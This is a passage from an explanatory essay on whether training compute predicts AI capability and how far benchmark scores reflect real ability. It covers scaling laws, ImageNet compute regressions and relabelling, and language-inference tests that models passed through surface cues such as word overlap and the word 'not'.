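# Does Compute Predict AI Capability, and What Do Benchmarks Measure?

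## The two questions, and the terms they need

Deep learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which computer programs called neural networks learn from examples. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, which are numbers, sometimes billions of them, until its outputs are close to the desired ones. The large language models behind today's chatbots are neural networks, and so are many systems that recognise images or play Go. Researchers track the progress of such systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

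Two claims about that progress are common. One is that it follows computing power, so anyone who knows how much computation goes into training a system can predict roughly how good the system will be. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, gives a blunt version on its overview page, *AI scaling*, which states that training with more compute, power and data "has consistently led to better performance". The rival claim is that much of the progress is "hoop jumping", meaning that developers prepare systems for particular tests, the systems pass, and little changes outside the tests.

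People argue about the two questions together because most of the evidence for the compute claim is test scores. If scores rise smoothly with compute, we can predict next year's scores from next year's computing budget. But this is a useful forecast of capability only to the extent that the scores measure capability. Both ideas already appear in *performance trends in ai* (srconstantin, 2017), which gathered results from chess, Go, image recognition, speech and translation. For games, srconstantin concluded that "you get out what you put in", meaning that exponential growth in data and hardware gave exponential growth in performance. At the end of the same post, however, srconstantin doubted that any of this was more than a string of better narrow systems.

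### How shared test sets became the yardstick

Researchers were testing machines on common data before deep learning. Around 1960, several American laboratories were building programs to read handwritten characters, and each tested its program on its own characters. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how Highleyman and Kamentsky, two researchers at Bell Labs, had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, put the 1,800 characters on punch cards, and ran other people's methods on them. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy got 19.6% on these characters. Highleyman then offered copies by post to anyone who would pay for reproduction and shipping, but warned that a proper standard should be more complete than his data. Bledsoe, who used the characters, trained his program on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. This was probably the first recorded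 split between a training set and a test set. A program can memorise its training examples, so only unseen ones show whether it has learned anything more general.

Benchmarking gained official backing in 1986 through the Common Task Framework, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. DARPA's generous AI grants of the 1960s had ended in disappointment and mistrust, and the new programme required defined tasks, shared data and neutral scoring by NIST, the national standards institute. Funders could now judge progress by a score instead of relying on researchers' own accounts. Twenty years later, Netflix offered a million dollars for a 10% improvement in its film recommendations and kept one test set private so that nobody could tailor a model to it. A team reached the target in 2009, but Orr and Kang report that Netflix never used the winning system because the extra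 accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering work.

Under statistical theory, researchers should lock their test sets away, but they put them on the internet, where everyone could tune models against them. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". He points out that the ranking of models on one dataset, surprisingly, usually carries over to another, although their accuracy does not, even when the datasets are similar. This finding comes from image recognition, where rival teams trained on the same pictures. Language models train on huge collections of web text that differ from maker to maker, so outsiders cannot tell how well each model's training has prepared it for a given test, and the rankings have become doubtful too.

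### Compute, loss and the power law

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) estimates it for language models as C ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 4 × 10²² FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in total.

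Inference compute is the number of operations a trained model performs each time it answers, and is separate from training compute. A model that writes out pages of working before answering uses far more inference compute than one that answers immediately, and may score higher without further training.

A language model learns by predicting the next token of a text, and its loss is its average error at doing so. The usual measure, cross-entropy, takes the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. That is 0.69 if the model gave it one chance in two, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. A scaling law is a fitted formula that ties loss, or some other error, to compute, model size or data. In its simplest form it is a power law:

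error = a × C^(−b)

Here a sets the general level and b sets how steeply error falls as compute C grows. At b = 0.1, ten times the compute multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or about 0.79, a cut of 21%. Halving the error takes 2^(1/0.1) = 2¹⁰ times the compute, about a thousandfold. Modest differences in b have very large effects, as a little arithmetic with the fivefold yearly growth makes plain:

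| b | Cut in error from ten times the compute | Compute needed to halve the error | Years to get there at fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11% | about 1,000,000 times | 8.6 |
| 0.1 | 21% | about 1,000 times | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 50% | about 10 times | 1.4 |

The power law is a straight line when both axes are logarithmic. Much of its appeal is that a forecaster need only extend the line, but doing so assumes that it stays straight beyond the largest model anyone has trained. The formulas for language-model loss also include a floor that loss cannot go below, however much compute is used. Error depends on methods as well as compute. Better methods reach the same performance with less compute, a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Such methods arrive year by year as the amount of compute used also grows, so a graph of models from different years mixes the two effects, and researchers have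 to separate them before attributing the slope to compute.

### Loss, scores and usefulness

"Compute predicts capability" can mean that compute predicts loss, benchmark scores, or how useful a system is. The evidence is strongest for loss and weakest for usefulness.

Compute predicts loss well. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that the original scaling laws concern loss, which is the error in predicting held-out text from the same source as the training text. This is the old train-and-test setup on a very large scale. However, hardly anyone wants a language model just because its loss is low.

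Predicting benchmark scores takes a further step, which is to convert loss into a score. Loss is a positive number with no upper limit that falls as a model improves, whereas a score rises from 0 towards 1. Researchers usually relate the two with an S-shaped curve, which is flat near the bottom, steep in the middle and flat again near the top. This conversion can be rough. Kearns cites a modular arithmetic task on which small models seemed unable to do anything, until accuracy began to climb suddenly past about 10²² FLOP of training. A forecaster could not have located that point from the smoothly falling loss.

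Few studies have measured usefulness directly. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) gave over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers professional tasks of about 26 minutes each. Participants worked with one of thirteen language models or with none, and were paid extra for work that experts graded highly. Ten times the training compute was associated with about 6% less time per task. However, the p-value was about 0.31, so if compute made no difference, chance would produce an estimate at least this large about three times in ten. Merali's headline finding is that compute accounts for 56% of the yearly gain in speed and better algorithms for 44%, but this split depends on the same uncertain estimate.

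Compute predicted the quality of the models' own work, but not the quality of the work people did with their help. When models did the analytical tasks alone, each tenfold increase in compute added about half a point on a seven-point scale (p < 0.01), and the best models averaged above 6, compared with 3.52 for unaided people. When people did the tasks with a model's help, the grade stayed at about 4.35 whichever model they used (p ≈ 0.85). Merali's interpretation is that people improved the drafts of weak models and made those of strong models worse.

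This result supports only limited conclusions, since the participants had a plain chat window with few tools. In Merali's earlier experiment, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), translators' earnings per minute did rise, by 16.1% for every tenfold increase in the model's training compute (p = 0.001). Whether compute predicts usefulness seems to depend a good deal on the job and on what the worker does with the output.

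### What can come between a score and an ability

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a mathematics benchmark, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is how well a benchmark measures the phenomenon it is meant to measure.

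Construct validity can fail in ways that are easy to miss. AIME, an American mathematics competition now used as a benchmark for language models, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues note that a high score is therefore poor evidence that a model can do arithmetic with large numbers. They reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 53.4% of the articles offered some evidence of construct validity and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53.4% is a generous count because it includes articles whose authors merely suggested that their design captured users' intentions better.

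A shortcut is a cue that gives the right answer on the test but fails when conditions change. Suppose the correct option in a multiple-choice test tends to be the longest. A model that has learned to pick the longest option will score well without understanding the subject, and its score will look the same as that of a model that does understand it.

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Orr and Kang mention a dataset, widely used to train language models, that contained examples from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding. Training on the test task means training on material of the same kind as the test, but not on the test items themselves. Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors, who coined the term, do not regard it as malpractice. For example, the makers of the language model StableLM 2 rewrote some of their training text to look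 more like question answering. Hardt compares such a model to a student who has crammed for the exam and may beat a better student who has not.

Developers can check for contamination by comparing training data with test items. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for identical passages, near-duplicates and similar meaning. A clean result rules out copying, as far as the method can detect it, but doesn't show how much of the gain comes from practice on similar tasks. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore devised an experiment that gives every model the same practice before the test.

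The harness is the software around a model during a test, including its prompts, tools, memory and limits. Merali's chat window was a sparse harness, and Merali concedes that it may have understated what the models could do on tasks that need tools. When two scores come from different harnesses, the difference between them may be due to the harnesses rather than the models.

A benchmark can also become saturated, which means the top scores are so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one system from another. Even before that point, the maximum score can make progress appear to slow. srconstantin first wrote that progress in image recognition was slowing down, but later noted in a correction that gains in raw accuracy must shrink because accuracy cannot pass 100%. On a logarithmic scale of the error rate, the correction said, improvement from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear apart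 from a jump in 2012. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that most AI benchmarks saturate within years or even months. One remedy is to combine many benchmarks on a single scale, as Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index (ECI), which infers one score for each model from many benchmarks. Another is to replace the percentage score with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

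### Hoop jumping, weak and strong

Hoop jumping is an informal term for passing a test by preparing for it, without having the wider ability the test is supposed to show. The accusation of hoop jumping has a weaker and a stronger form, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing the two.

The weak claim is that part of a score is specific to the test. Almost everyone who works on benchmarks would accept it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, warns that beating people on a benchmark named after an ability is not the same as beating them at the ability. One can accept that and still think the benchmark is informative. The strong claim is that nearly all of the score is specific to the test. An article from the University of Sydney (2026) comes close to this claim. It argues that the understanding a person needs to pass the bar exam carries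 over to legal work, but that for AI the exam "measures only performance on the test itself".

If the strong claim were true in its crudest form, with separate preparation for each test, a model's score on one benchmark would do little to predict its score on another. But Kearns reports an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 language models, in which the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.73. This counts against the crude form, though a defender could fairly reply that the benchmarks resemble one another, and that a model that is good at exam questions in general will do well on all of them. More exams of the same sort cannot settle this, so we need to look at some outcome that is not an exam.

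The compute claim and the hoop-jumping claim can also both be true. Scores might follow compute closely enough to be forecast years ahead and still measure little beyond the tests. Any benchmark therefore raises two separate questions. The first is whether compute predicted the score, meaning that someone who knew the results of earlier models and the training compute of the next one could have named its score beforehand, rather than only fitting a curve afterwards. The second is whether the score predicted anything outside the test, such as performance on fresh problems of the same kind, on other tests of the same ability, or on work that somebody wanted done.

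## ImageNet: recognition error against computing power

ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers have used since 2010 to compare programs that recognise objects. The annual ImageNet contest supplied about 1.26 million training images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, had sorted them into 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. A trained program has to name the class of images it has not seen. Its top-1 error is the share of images on which its first guess is wrong, and its top-5 error is the share on which the official label is missing from its first five guesses.

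The winner in 2010 combined hand-designed image features with a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, and had a top-5 error of 28.2%. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with an error of 16.4%. Their entry, AlexNet, was a neural network trained for five or six days on two graphics processors. Most later entrants used deep learning. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* attributes the shift to deep learning to graphics processors, which by 2012 ran neural networks more than 35 times faster than earlier hardware.

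Moritz Hardt dates the end of the ImageNet era to when transformers, the networks behind today's language models, took over text processing. ImageNet is still useful for studying how recognition error changes with compute, because researchers ran hundreds of published networks on the same test over a decade.

### What the regression found

Thompson and his co-authors released their study in 2020 and revised it in 2022. For the revision they collected 1,527 papers on tasks such as image classification, object detection, translation and question answering, and searched them by hand for error rates and compute. The papers described 785 models, but most papers gave too little detail to estimate the compute. For 91 models, the team could calculate the arithmetic operations used in training by multiplying the operations in one pass through the network by the number of passes. For 114, they could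 multiply the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This measure is less precise because it depends on how efficiently the hardware ran.

Thompson's team fitted the power law of the previous section to the 80 ImageNet models that had operation counts, regressing the logarithm of top-1 error on the logarithm of compute. The slope b was 0.082, and compute explained 71% of the variance. At that slope, ten times the compute cuts the error by 17%, and halving the error takes about 4,500 times the compute, with a 95% interval of roughly 1,500 to 17,500. The paper also gives the result as an exponent, 1/b, of about 12, meaning that compute grows as the twelfth power of performance, defined as one divided by the error.

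Theory had suggested that the exponent could be no lower than 4. If a network needs more parameters than it has training examples, the number of parameters must grow at least as fast as the number of examples, n. Training compute is proportional to parameters times examples, so it grows at least as fast as n². Prediction error falls no faster than 1/√n, so halving it takes at least four times the examples and sixteen times the compute, or 2⁴. The limit strictly applies to a different measure of error from the share of images misclassified, but the gap between 4 and 12 is large, and the authors took it as a sign that much more efficient methods might exist.

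For SQuAD 1.1, a test in which programs answer questions about a passage of text, the exponent was 10.5 and compute explained 87% of the variance. These figures come from only twelve models, those with reported hardware, so they may not be stronger evidence than the ImageNet result. For the task of picking out names in text, another twelve models gave an exponent of 37, with an interval from 20 to 200.

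Even the ImageNet exponent changed a good deal between versions. In 2020 Thompson and colleagues used 1,058 papers and measured the operations in a single pass through each network, not in its whole training. They got an exponent of 9, and compute explained 43% of the variance. At that exponent, halving the error takes about 500 times the compute, against 4,500 times in the revision, so a forecaster who relied on the first estimate would have underestimated the compute needed by a factor of nine. The 2020 interval was wide enough to include both exponents, though, and the revision's better measure of compute gave a better fit, as one would expect if compute matters.

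### The forecast, and what became of it

The 2022 revision extended the trend to 5% and 1% top-1 error, using both the power law and an exponential curve. The authors thought the two curves fitted the existing models about equally well.

| Top-1 error | Compute and cost under the power law | Compute and cost under the exponential curve |
|---|---|---|
| 9% (the best in 2022) | 10²³ FLOP, $1 million | 10²⁴ FLOP, $10 million |
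| 5% | 10²⁶ FLOP, $1 billion | 10³⁰ FLOP, $100 trillion |
| 1% | 10³³ FLOP, $10¹⁶ | 10⁹² FLOP, $10⁷⁵ |

Two curves that match on past results give compute estimates that differ by four orders of magnitude for the nearer target and by 59 orders of magnitude for the farther one. The regression therefore supports a claim about the range of compute that researchers had already tried, and very little beyond it. The authors meant the figures to show how much methods would have to improve in efficiency, and did not expect anyone to reach the targets by adding compute alone. They warned that the computing burden would soon hold deep learning back in a range of applications.

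The general warning has not come true so far. The paper estimated that reaching an error of 5% would take 567 times as much compute as the best model of 2022. At the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI reports for frontier language models, an increase of that size takes just under four years. Developers kept paying for growth of this order, but for language models, where a better system could earn money. They had no comparable reason to spend a billion dollars on ImageNet.

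The targets also turned out to be badly defined. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) rechecked ImageNet's validation images and judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reviews an earlier effort that put the figure nearer 20%. If 12% is right, a program that named every object correctly would have an official error of around 12%. CoCa, the model with the 9% error in the table, must therefore have given the official label on at least 3% of all images where Volkov's team thinks that label is wrong. Presumably it had learned the labellers' habits from the training set. Reaching a 5% error would require matching even more of these incorrect labels, so it is hard to see what that would prove about vision.

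### Compute or the calendar?

A regression of error on compute alone overstates the effect of compute, because methods also improved over the same years. When Thompson and colleagues added the year of publication to their regression, the explained variance rose from 71% to 82% and b fell from 0.082 to 0.065. With the year held fixed, halving the error takes more than 40,000 times the compute. Three years of better methods reduced error about as much as a tenfold increase in compute.

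To split the credit between compute and date, a regression must rely on models that lie off the common trend, such as small networks from late years or large ones from early years. If compute had tracked the date exactly, any split would fit the data equally well. The year term also assumes that methods improved at a constant rate and helped networks of every size equally. The second assumption is doubtful. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose own attempt at the split comes below, mention an experiment by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, who ran a miniature vision transformer with the same compute as a network from 1989 and got poor results. Some methods help only at large scale, so their gains cannot be cleanly divided between method and compute.

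Comparing different sizes of a single design is one way to separate the effect of compute from that of time. Measured by operations in one pass, the exponent was 12.3 for the EfficientNet family and 12.2 for the whole field, which is decent evidence that the slope isn't just an effect of dates. But the exponent for another family, NASNet, was 5.3, which would mean that extra compute reduces error far more. Thompson's team suspect that the smaller NASNets were poor, which made the large ones look good by comparison. They add that a NASNet using as much compute as one of the largest vision models should have beaten the record by more than two percentage points, and none had. This last argument is weak, since perhaps nobody had trained a NASNet with that much compute.

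Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, held accuracy fixed at AlexNet's level, 79.1% top-5, and calculated how much compute later networks needed to reach it. They trained each network from public code and multiplied the operations per image by the number of images processed by the time the network matched AlexNet. By 2019 the compute needed had fallen 44-fold, halving about every 16 months. Over the same seven years, by their estimate, Moore's law made hardware 11 times more efficient. The most efficient network, EfficientNet-b0, used about one twenty-second of AlexNet's passes through the training images and half the operations in each pass.

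The 44-fold figure is uncertain. AlexNet was within 0.3 points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and if training had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Small changes to the later networks' training schedules often changed their measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. The figure may also be too low, because nobody had tuned the later networks to reach AlexNet's accuracy with little compute, whereas AlexNet was the right size for it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* adds that the method omits AlexNet's own efficiency gain over earlier systems, which might have needed enormous amounts of compute to match its accuracy.

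Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, object to using a fixed accuracy target. Methods seem to matter little if the target is easy, because old designs can reach it with a bit more compute, but they seem to account for all the progress if it is so hard that old designs may not reach it with any amount of compute. In their calculations, the halving time was 7.7 months for a top-1 accuracy of 60% and under one month for 88%. Hernandez and Brown had the same concern and tried a second target, the accuracy of a 2015 network called ResNet-50, where they found a halving time of 17 months, close to the original 16. This is somewhat reassuring, but later networks easily passed both targets, and the dispute concerns the frontier, where there are no old designs to compare.

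Erdil and Besiroglu extended the data from Thompson's team and estimated how much of the progress came from compute, training data and methods. In their model, accuracy is the product of two S-shaped curves, one for compute and one for data, and either input can become more effective over time. To attribute the progress between two networks, they switched compute, data and year from the old values to the new in every possible order and averaged the gain from each. Methods accounted for about 71% of the progress from AlexNet to ResNeXt-101, a 2017 network, but only 25% of the progress from ResNeXt-101 to BiT-L, a larger network trained on more images. Compute accounted for 29% of the first improvement and 50% of the second.

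Erdil and Besiroglu estimate overall that better methods halved the compute requirement every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. (For language models, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) gives 8.4 months.) The interval is wide because quite different ways of dividing the credit fitted the data about equally well, and they needed prior assumptions to keep the estimates for training data realistic. Their results support the view that compute and methods both mattered a lot, but they don't establish a precise ratio between them.

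Compute and date together described the ImageNet scores well. The regression that Thompson's team ran on both typically misses by about 10% of the error rate, so a network with a predicted error of 20% would have landed between 18% and 22% about two times in three. But those misses are measured on the same 80 models the team used to fit the regression, and predicting the score of a future model is harder.

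The closest thing to an advance forecast is an older, simpler analysis from 2017 by Sarah Constantin, who writes as srconstantin. After surveying AI trends, she plotted the negative logarithm of the error on six image benchmarks and redrew the ImageNet results in the same way. The lines all rose, with the possible exception of the one for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Several were clearly straight, as was ImageNet's. She concluded that continuing in the same way would bring steady improvement in narrow AI for a while, and that the curve would not bend upwards.

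Later results support Constantin. AlexNet's top-1 error was about 43.5% in 2012, the best network in a large comparison of 2018 models had 17.1%, and CoCa had 9% in 2022. Error therefore fell by 14% a year in the first period and 15% a year in the second. Her explanation for the trend is less well supported. She plotted results against date and inferred from Moore's law that returns to computing power were roughly linear, with each additional processor helping about as much as the last. But the compute used in the largest training runs of all kinds grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, far faster than Moore's law. And under a power law, each doubling of compute cuts error by the same proportion, so each additional processor helps less than the one before. Her trend over time suggested that progress would continue, but it could not show how much computing power that would take.

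### New photographs, nearly the same ranking

By 2019 researchers had been tuning networks against the same ImageNet validation images for most of a decade. If the networks had been learning the quirks of those images, the falling error would have been weak evidence of progress in recognising objects. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked for this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and gave Mechanical Turk workers the original instructions. They then tested published models ranging from AlexNet and an older method to the best networks of 2018.

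Every model did worse, by 11 to 14 percentage points in most cases. The best fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. In top-5 accuracy the best model fell from 96% to 90%, about the level of the contest winner of 2013, so the new images wiped out roughly five years of progress. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. AlexNet stood 64th on both lists, and the model in first place slipped to third. A straight line described the relation between the two scores:

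new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points

The slope is evidence against the simplest explanation, that networks improved only by being tuned to the old test. Later networks came out of more rounds of tuning on the old images, so if tuning had produced their gains, they should have lost the most accuracy on new ones. They lost slightly less than earlier networks, with each point gained on the old test matched by a gain of 1.11 points on the new one. Recht and colleagues concede that they cannot rule out that tuning inflated every model's score by the same amount. The drop is also too large to be due to chance, which would move a score by only about a point on a test of this size.

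Their explanation is that the new photographs were a little harder. For each image, they knew what fraction of workers had picked it as an example of its class. When they built a test from the images that workers picked most often, accuracy was on average 2 points higher than on the original test. When they matched the original test's pick rate as closely as they could, accuracy was 12 points lower. Both tests contained correctly labelled Flickr photographs from the same pool. The 14-point gap between them was about as wide as the range of accuracy among the neural networks after AlexNet, excluding a few built to match AlexNet.

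A small model shows how every score can move while the order stays put. Suppose each network has a skill s and each image a difficulty t, and the network gets the image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. If difficulty varies normally around a mean m with variance v, the network's accuracy is

Φ((s − m) / √(v + 1))

Raising m lowers every network's accuracy, but a network with higher s is still more accurate than one with lower s. Recht's team offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It requires that the same images be hard for all the networks, which is plausible for networks trained on the same pictures.

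The drop also matters for the compute claim, because the power law's exponent depends partly on the photographs in the test. Between AlexNet and the best network of 2018, the error fell by a factor of 2.5 on the old images but only 2.0 on the new ones. For the same networks and the same compute, a power law through these two points would be a quarter flatter on the new test. If the same held for all the models in the Thompson team's regression, halving the error would take about 80,000 times the compute instead of 4,500 times.

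Hardt uses results like these to defend benchmarks. In his essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he argues that a benchmark's main scientific product is the ranking of models, not their scores. His most striking evidence is ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to differ from ImageNet in everything but size. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes how Salaudeen and Hardt trained six well-known designs from ImageNet's history on ImageNot and found gains similar to those on ImageNet. A lab could therefore have used the ImageNet ranking to choose a good design for ImageNot.

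This transfer is useful but limited. Salaudeen and Hardt trained each design from scratch on the new images, so their result concerns methods of learning, not how an already trained network performs in use. The evidence on trained networks is less encouraging. Thompson's team cite a 45% drop in performance on ObjectNet, a test set whose photographs avoid habits such as showing an object from its usual angle. The networks had apparently relied on those habits as shortcuts, a problem also found in language tests. A ranking can show which of two networks is better at spotting pedestrians, but not whether either is good enough to drive a car.

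Rankings are also easier to preserve when the models are of the same kind and their scores are far apart. Recht's models ranged from 21% to 83% in top-1 accuracy on the original images, and a shift in difficulty will not reorder models that far apart. Wrong labels begin to matter among the most accurate models. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) finds that on ImageNet-Hard, a harder relative of ImageNet, 42% to 48% of the top five models' errors fall on images whose labels look wrong. When Volkov and colleagues rescored models against their corrected ImageNet labels, networks trained in the traditional way on labelled images gained at most 1.2 points, while language models that accept images gained 5 to 6. The old and corrected labels can therefore rank the two kinds of model differently when the gap between their scores is smaller than the difference between those gains.

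## Language-inference tests that models passed by surface cues

When ImageNet models were tested on new photographs, every score fell but the ranking stayed almost the same. Language researchers used a harsher test than collecting more questions of the same kind. They hid part of each question, or rewrote questions so that a suspected shortcut would give the wrong answer, and checked whether the scores fell.

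Most of this work concerns natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence implies another. A program receives a premise and a hypothesis and chooses one of three labels. Entailment means the hypothesis must be true if the premise is, contradiction means it must be false, and neutral means it could be either. For example, if two dogs are running through a field, there are animals outdoors (entailment). They may be running to catch a stick (neutral), but they can't be sitting on a couch (contradiction).

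### Guessing the answer from half the question

Two large datasets dominated the field: SNLI, whose premises are image captions, and MultiNLI, which draws on several kinds of writing. For both, paid online workers read a premise and wrote three hypotheses, one for each label. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues suspected that the workers' writing habits revealed the correct labels.

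fastText is a simple classifier that uses only single words and pairs of neighbouring words. When trained on the hypotheses alone, it had no premises to compare them with, but it still labelled 67.0% of SNLI and 52% to 54% of MultiNLI correctly. Always giving the most common label scores about 35%. The SNLI score is roughly what you would get by knowing half the answers and guessing the rest.

The cues are what one would expect from workers in a hurry. The quickest way to write a true sentence is to make the premise vaguer, so "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment. Adding a reason produces a neutral sentence, which may or may not be true, and adding "nobody" or "not" produces a false one. "Cat" signalled contradiction in SNLI, probably because many captions describe dogs. Length was also a cue, since neutral hypotheses tended to be long and entailed ones short. The example about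 the two dogs comes from the instructions given to SNLI's workers, many of whom seem to have copied its pattern.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whether the better models of the time also used these cues. They split each test into easy pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly, and hard pairs, which it had not. The best of three leading models scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. The team concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues. The drop supports this conclusion, although pairs without an obvious cue may be harder for other reasons too. The model was also using something else, presumably the premise, because a model that used only fastText's cues would have got every hard pair wrong.

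Inference datasets other than SNLI and MultiNLI had the same problem. *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites a study by Poliak and colleagues in which models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

### Sentence pairs on which a simple rule fails

A model that uses the premise may still rely on a surface cue, such as word overlap. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) considered the rule "if every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, answer entailment". In MultiNLI's training data, 2,158 pairs fit this rule and 261 broke it, so a model that learned the rule would seldom be wrong on such pairs.

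McCoy and colleagues built a test called HANS from 30 sentence templates, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. It covers the word-overlap rule and two narrower versions of it. The rule gives the right answer in half the templates and the wrong answer in the other half. They mainly tested BERT, a model Google had pretrained on a very large body of text, after training it further on MultiNLI. BERT scored 84% on MultiNLI's own test. HANS has only two labels, so guessing would score 50%.

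| Rule for answering "entailment" | A pair on which the rule fails | BERT's accuracy where the rule works | BERT's accuracy where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the hypothesis's words are in the premise | The doctors visited the lawyer. / The lawyer visited the doctors. | 95% | 16% |
| The hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The senator near the lawyer danced. / The lawyer danced. | 99% | 4% |
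| The hypothesis is a complete clause or phrase of the premise | If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist. / The actor slept. | 98% | 16% |

Scores this far below chance mean BERT was applying a rule, since a model guessing at random would have been right about half the time. When the hypothesis swapped the subject and object, as in the example of the doctors and the lawyer, BERT was wrong every time.

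People also find HANS harder than MultiNLI. Three linguists averaged 97% on a sample, but online workers averaged 76%, even after McCoy and colleagues discarded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. Unlike BERT, the workers did about equally well whether the right answer was entailment (75%) or not (77%), so they were probably not following the rules in the table.

BERT's poor performance on HANS seems to have come more from its training data than from the model itself. McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to MultiNLI's 392,702 and trained BERT again. Its accuracy rose to about 100% in every part of HANS, while its MultiNLI score hardly moved, from 84.1% to 84.4%. Nobody could have told from the MultiNLI scores which version relied on word overlap.

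The retrained BERT might only have memorised thirty templates. McCoy and colleagues tested this by leaving six of them out of the extra training at a time. Accuracy rose from 1% to 93% on withheld pairs like "The secretary that admired the senator saw the actor", which does not imply that the senator saw the actor. But it fell from 39% to 8% on pairs like "The doctors saw the presidents and the tourists", which does not imply that the presidents saw the tourists, and from 100% to zero on valid inferences from passive sentences. The extra data still contained many passive sentences with invalid conclusions, so BERT had probably learned a new shortcut, treating the passive itself as a sign that a conclusion does not follow.

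### An argument test and the word "not"

The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task gives a program a claim, a reason and two possible linking assumptions, called warrants. The program must choose the warrant that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right warrant is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do. *The Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task* (2017) maintained that nobody could solve the task just by looking at which words occur.

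In a public competition on the task, all but one entry scored 60% or less, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT then reached 77% in the best of 20 runs, three points below the average for untrained people. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) were suspicious of this result because the items require knowledge of the world that nobody had given the model.

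Niven and Kao found that "not" appears in just one of the two warrants in 64% of items, and that the warrant containing it is right 61% of the time. Many other common words are weaker cues. When they trained BERT on the warrants alone, without the claim or the reason, its best run scored 71%. Adding the reason raised the best score by four points, and adding the claim instead raised it by two, so they conclude that cues account for BERT's entire 77%. That sum is rough, since gains from separate experiments need not add up and each figure is the best of many runs.

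Their next experiment is much more convincing. They gave every item a twin that negates the claim and reverses the right answer. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the right warrant is that all other search engines redirect to it. Each warrant is now right in one item and wrong in its twin, so its wording alone no longer indicates the answer. A person who can follow the argument should do almost as well as before. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and its average was 50%.

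The task's creators had gotten a similar result two years earlier, when their own models' accuracy fell to chance after they added reversed items to the training data. They took this as evidence that the task requires real reasoning. Niven and Kao's result suggests the simpler explanation that the reversed items had cancelled the cues.

Niven and Kao write that "BERT has learned nothing about argument comprehension". That is a fair conclusion about the BERT they trained, but the training set had only 1,210 items, most of them with a usable cue. Their result doesn't show whether BERT could have learned to follow arguments from better data.

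The experiment also bears on the claim about compute. The larger of two versions of BERT had a median score of 71% on the original items, and the smaller had 65%. This looks like progress with model size, but every model scored at chance on the balanced items. Two sizes of one model are weak evidence for a trend, but Niven and Kao also noticed that BERT relied on "not" less than simpler models did and picked up subtler combinations of cues. More powerful models can learn better shortcuts, in which case scores will rise with compute but still measure very little.

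### From passing to understanding

People who take a high score as a sign of understanding are relying, usually without spelling it out, on an argument like this:

1. Anyone who passes this test must understand language.
2. The model passes the test.
3. Therefore the model understands language.

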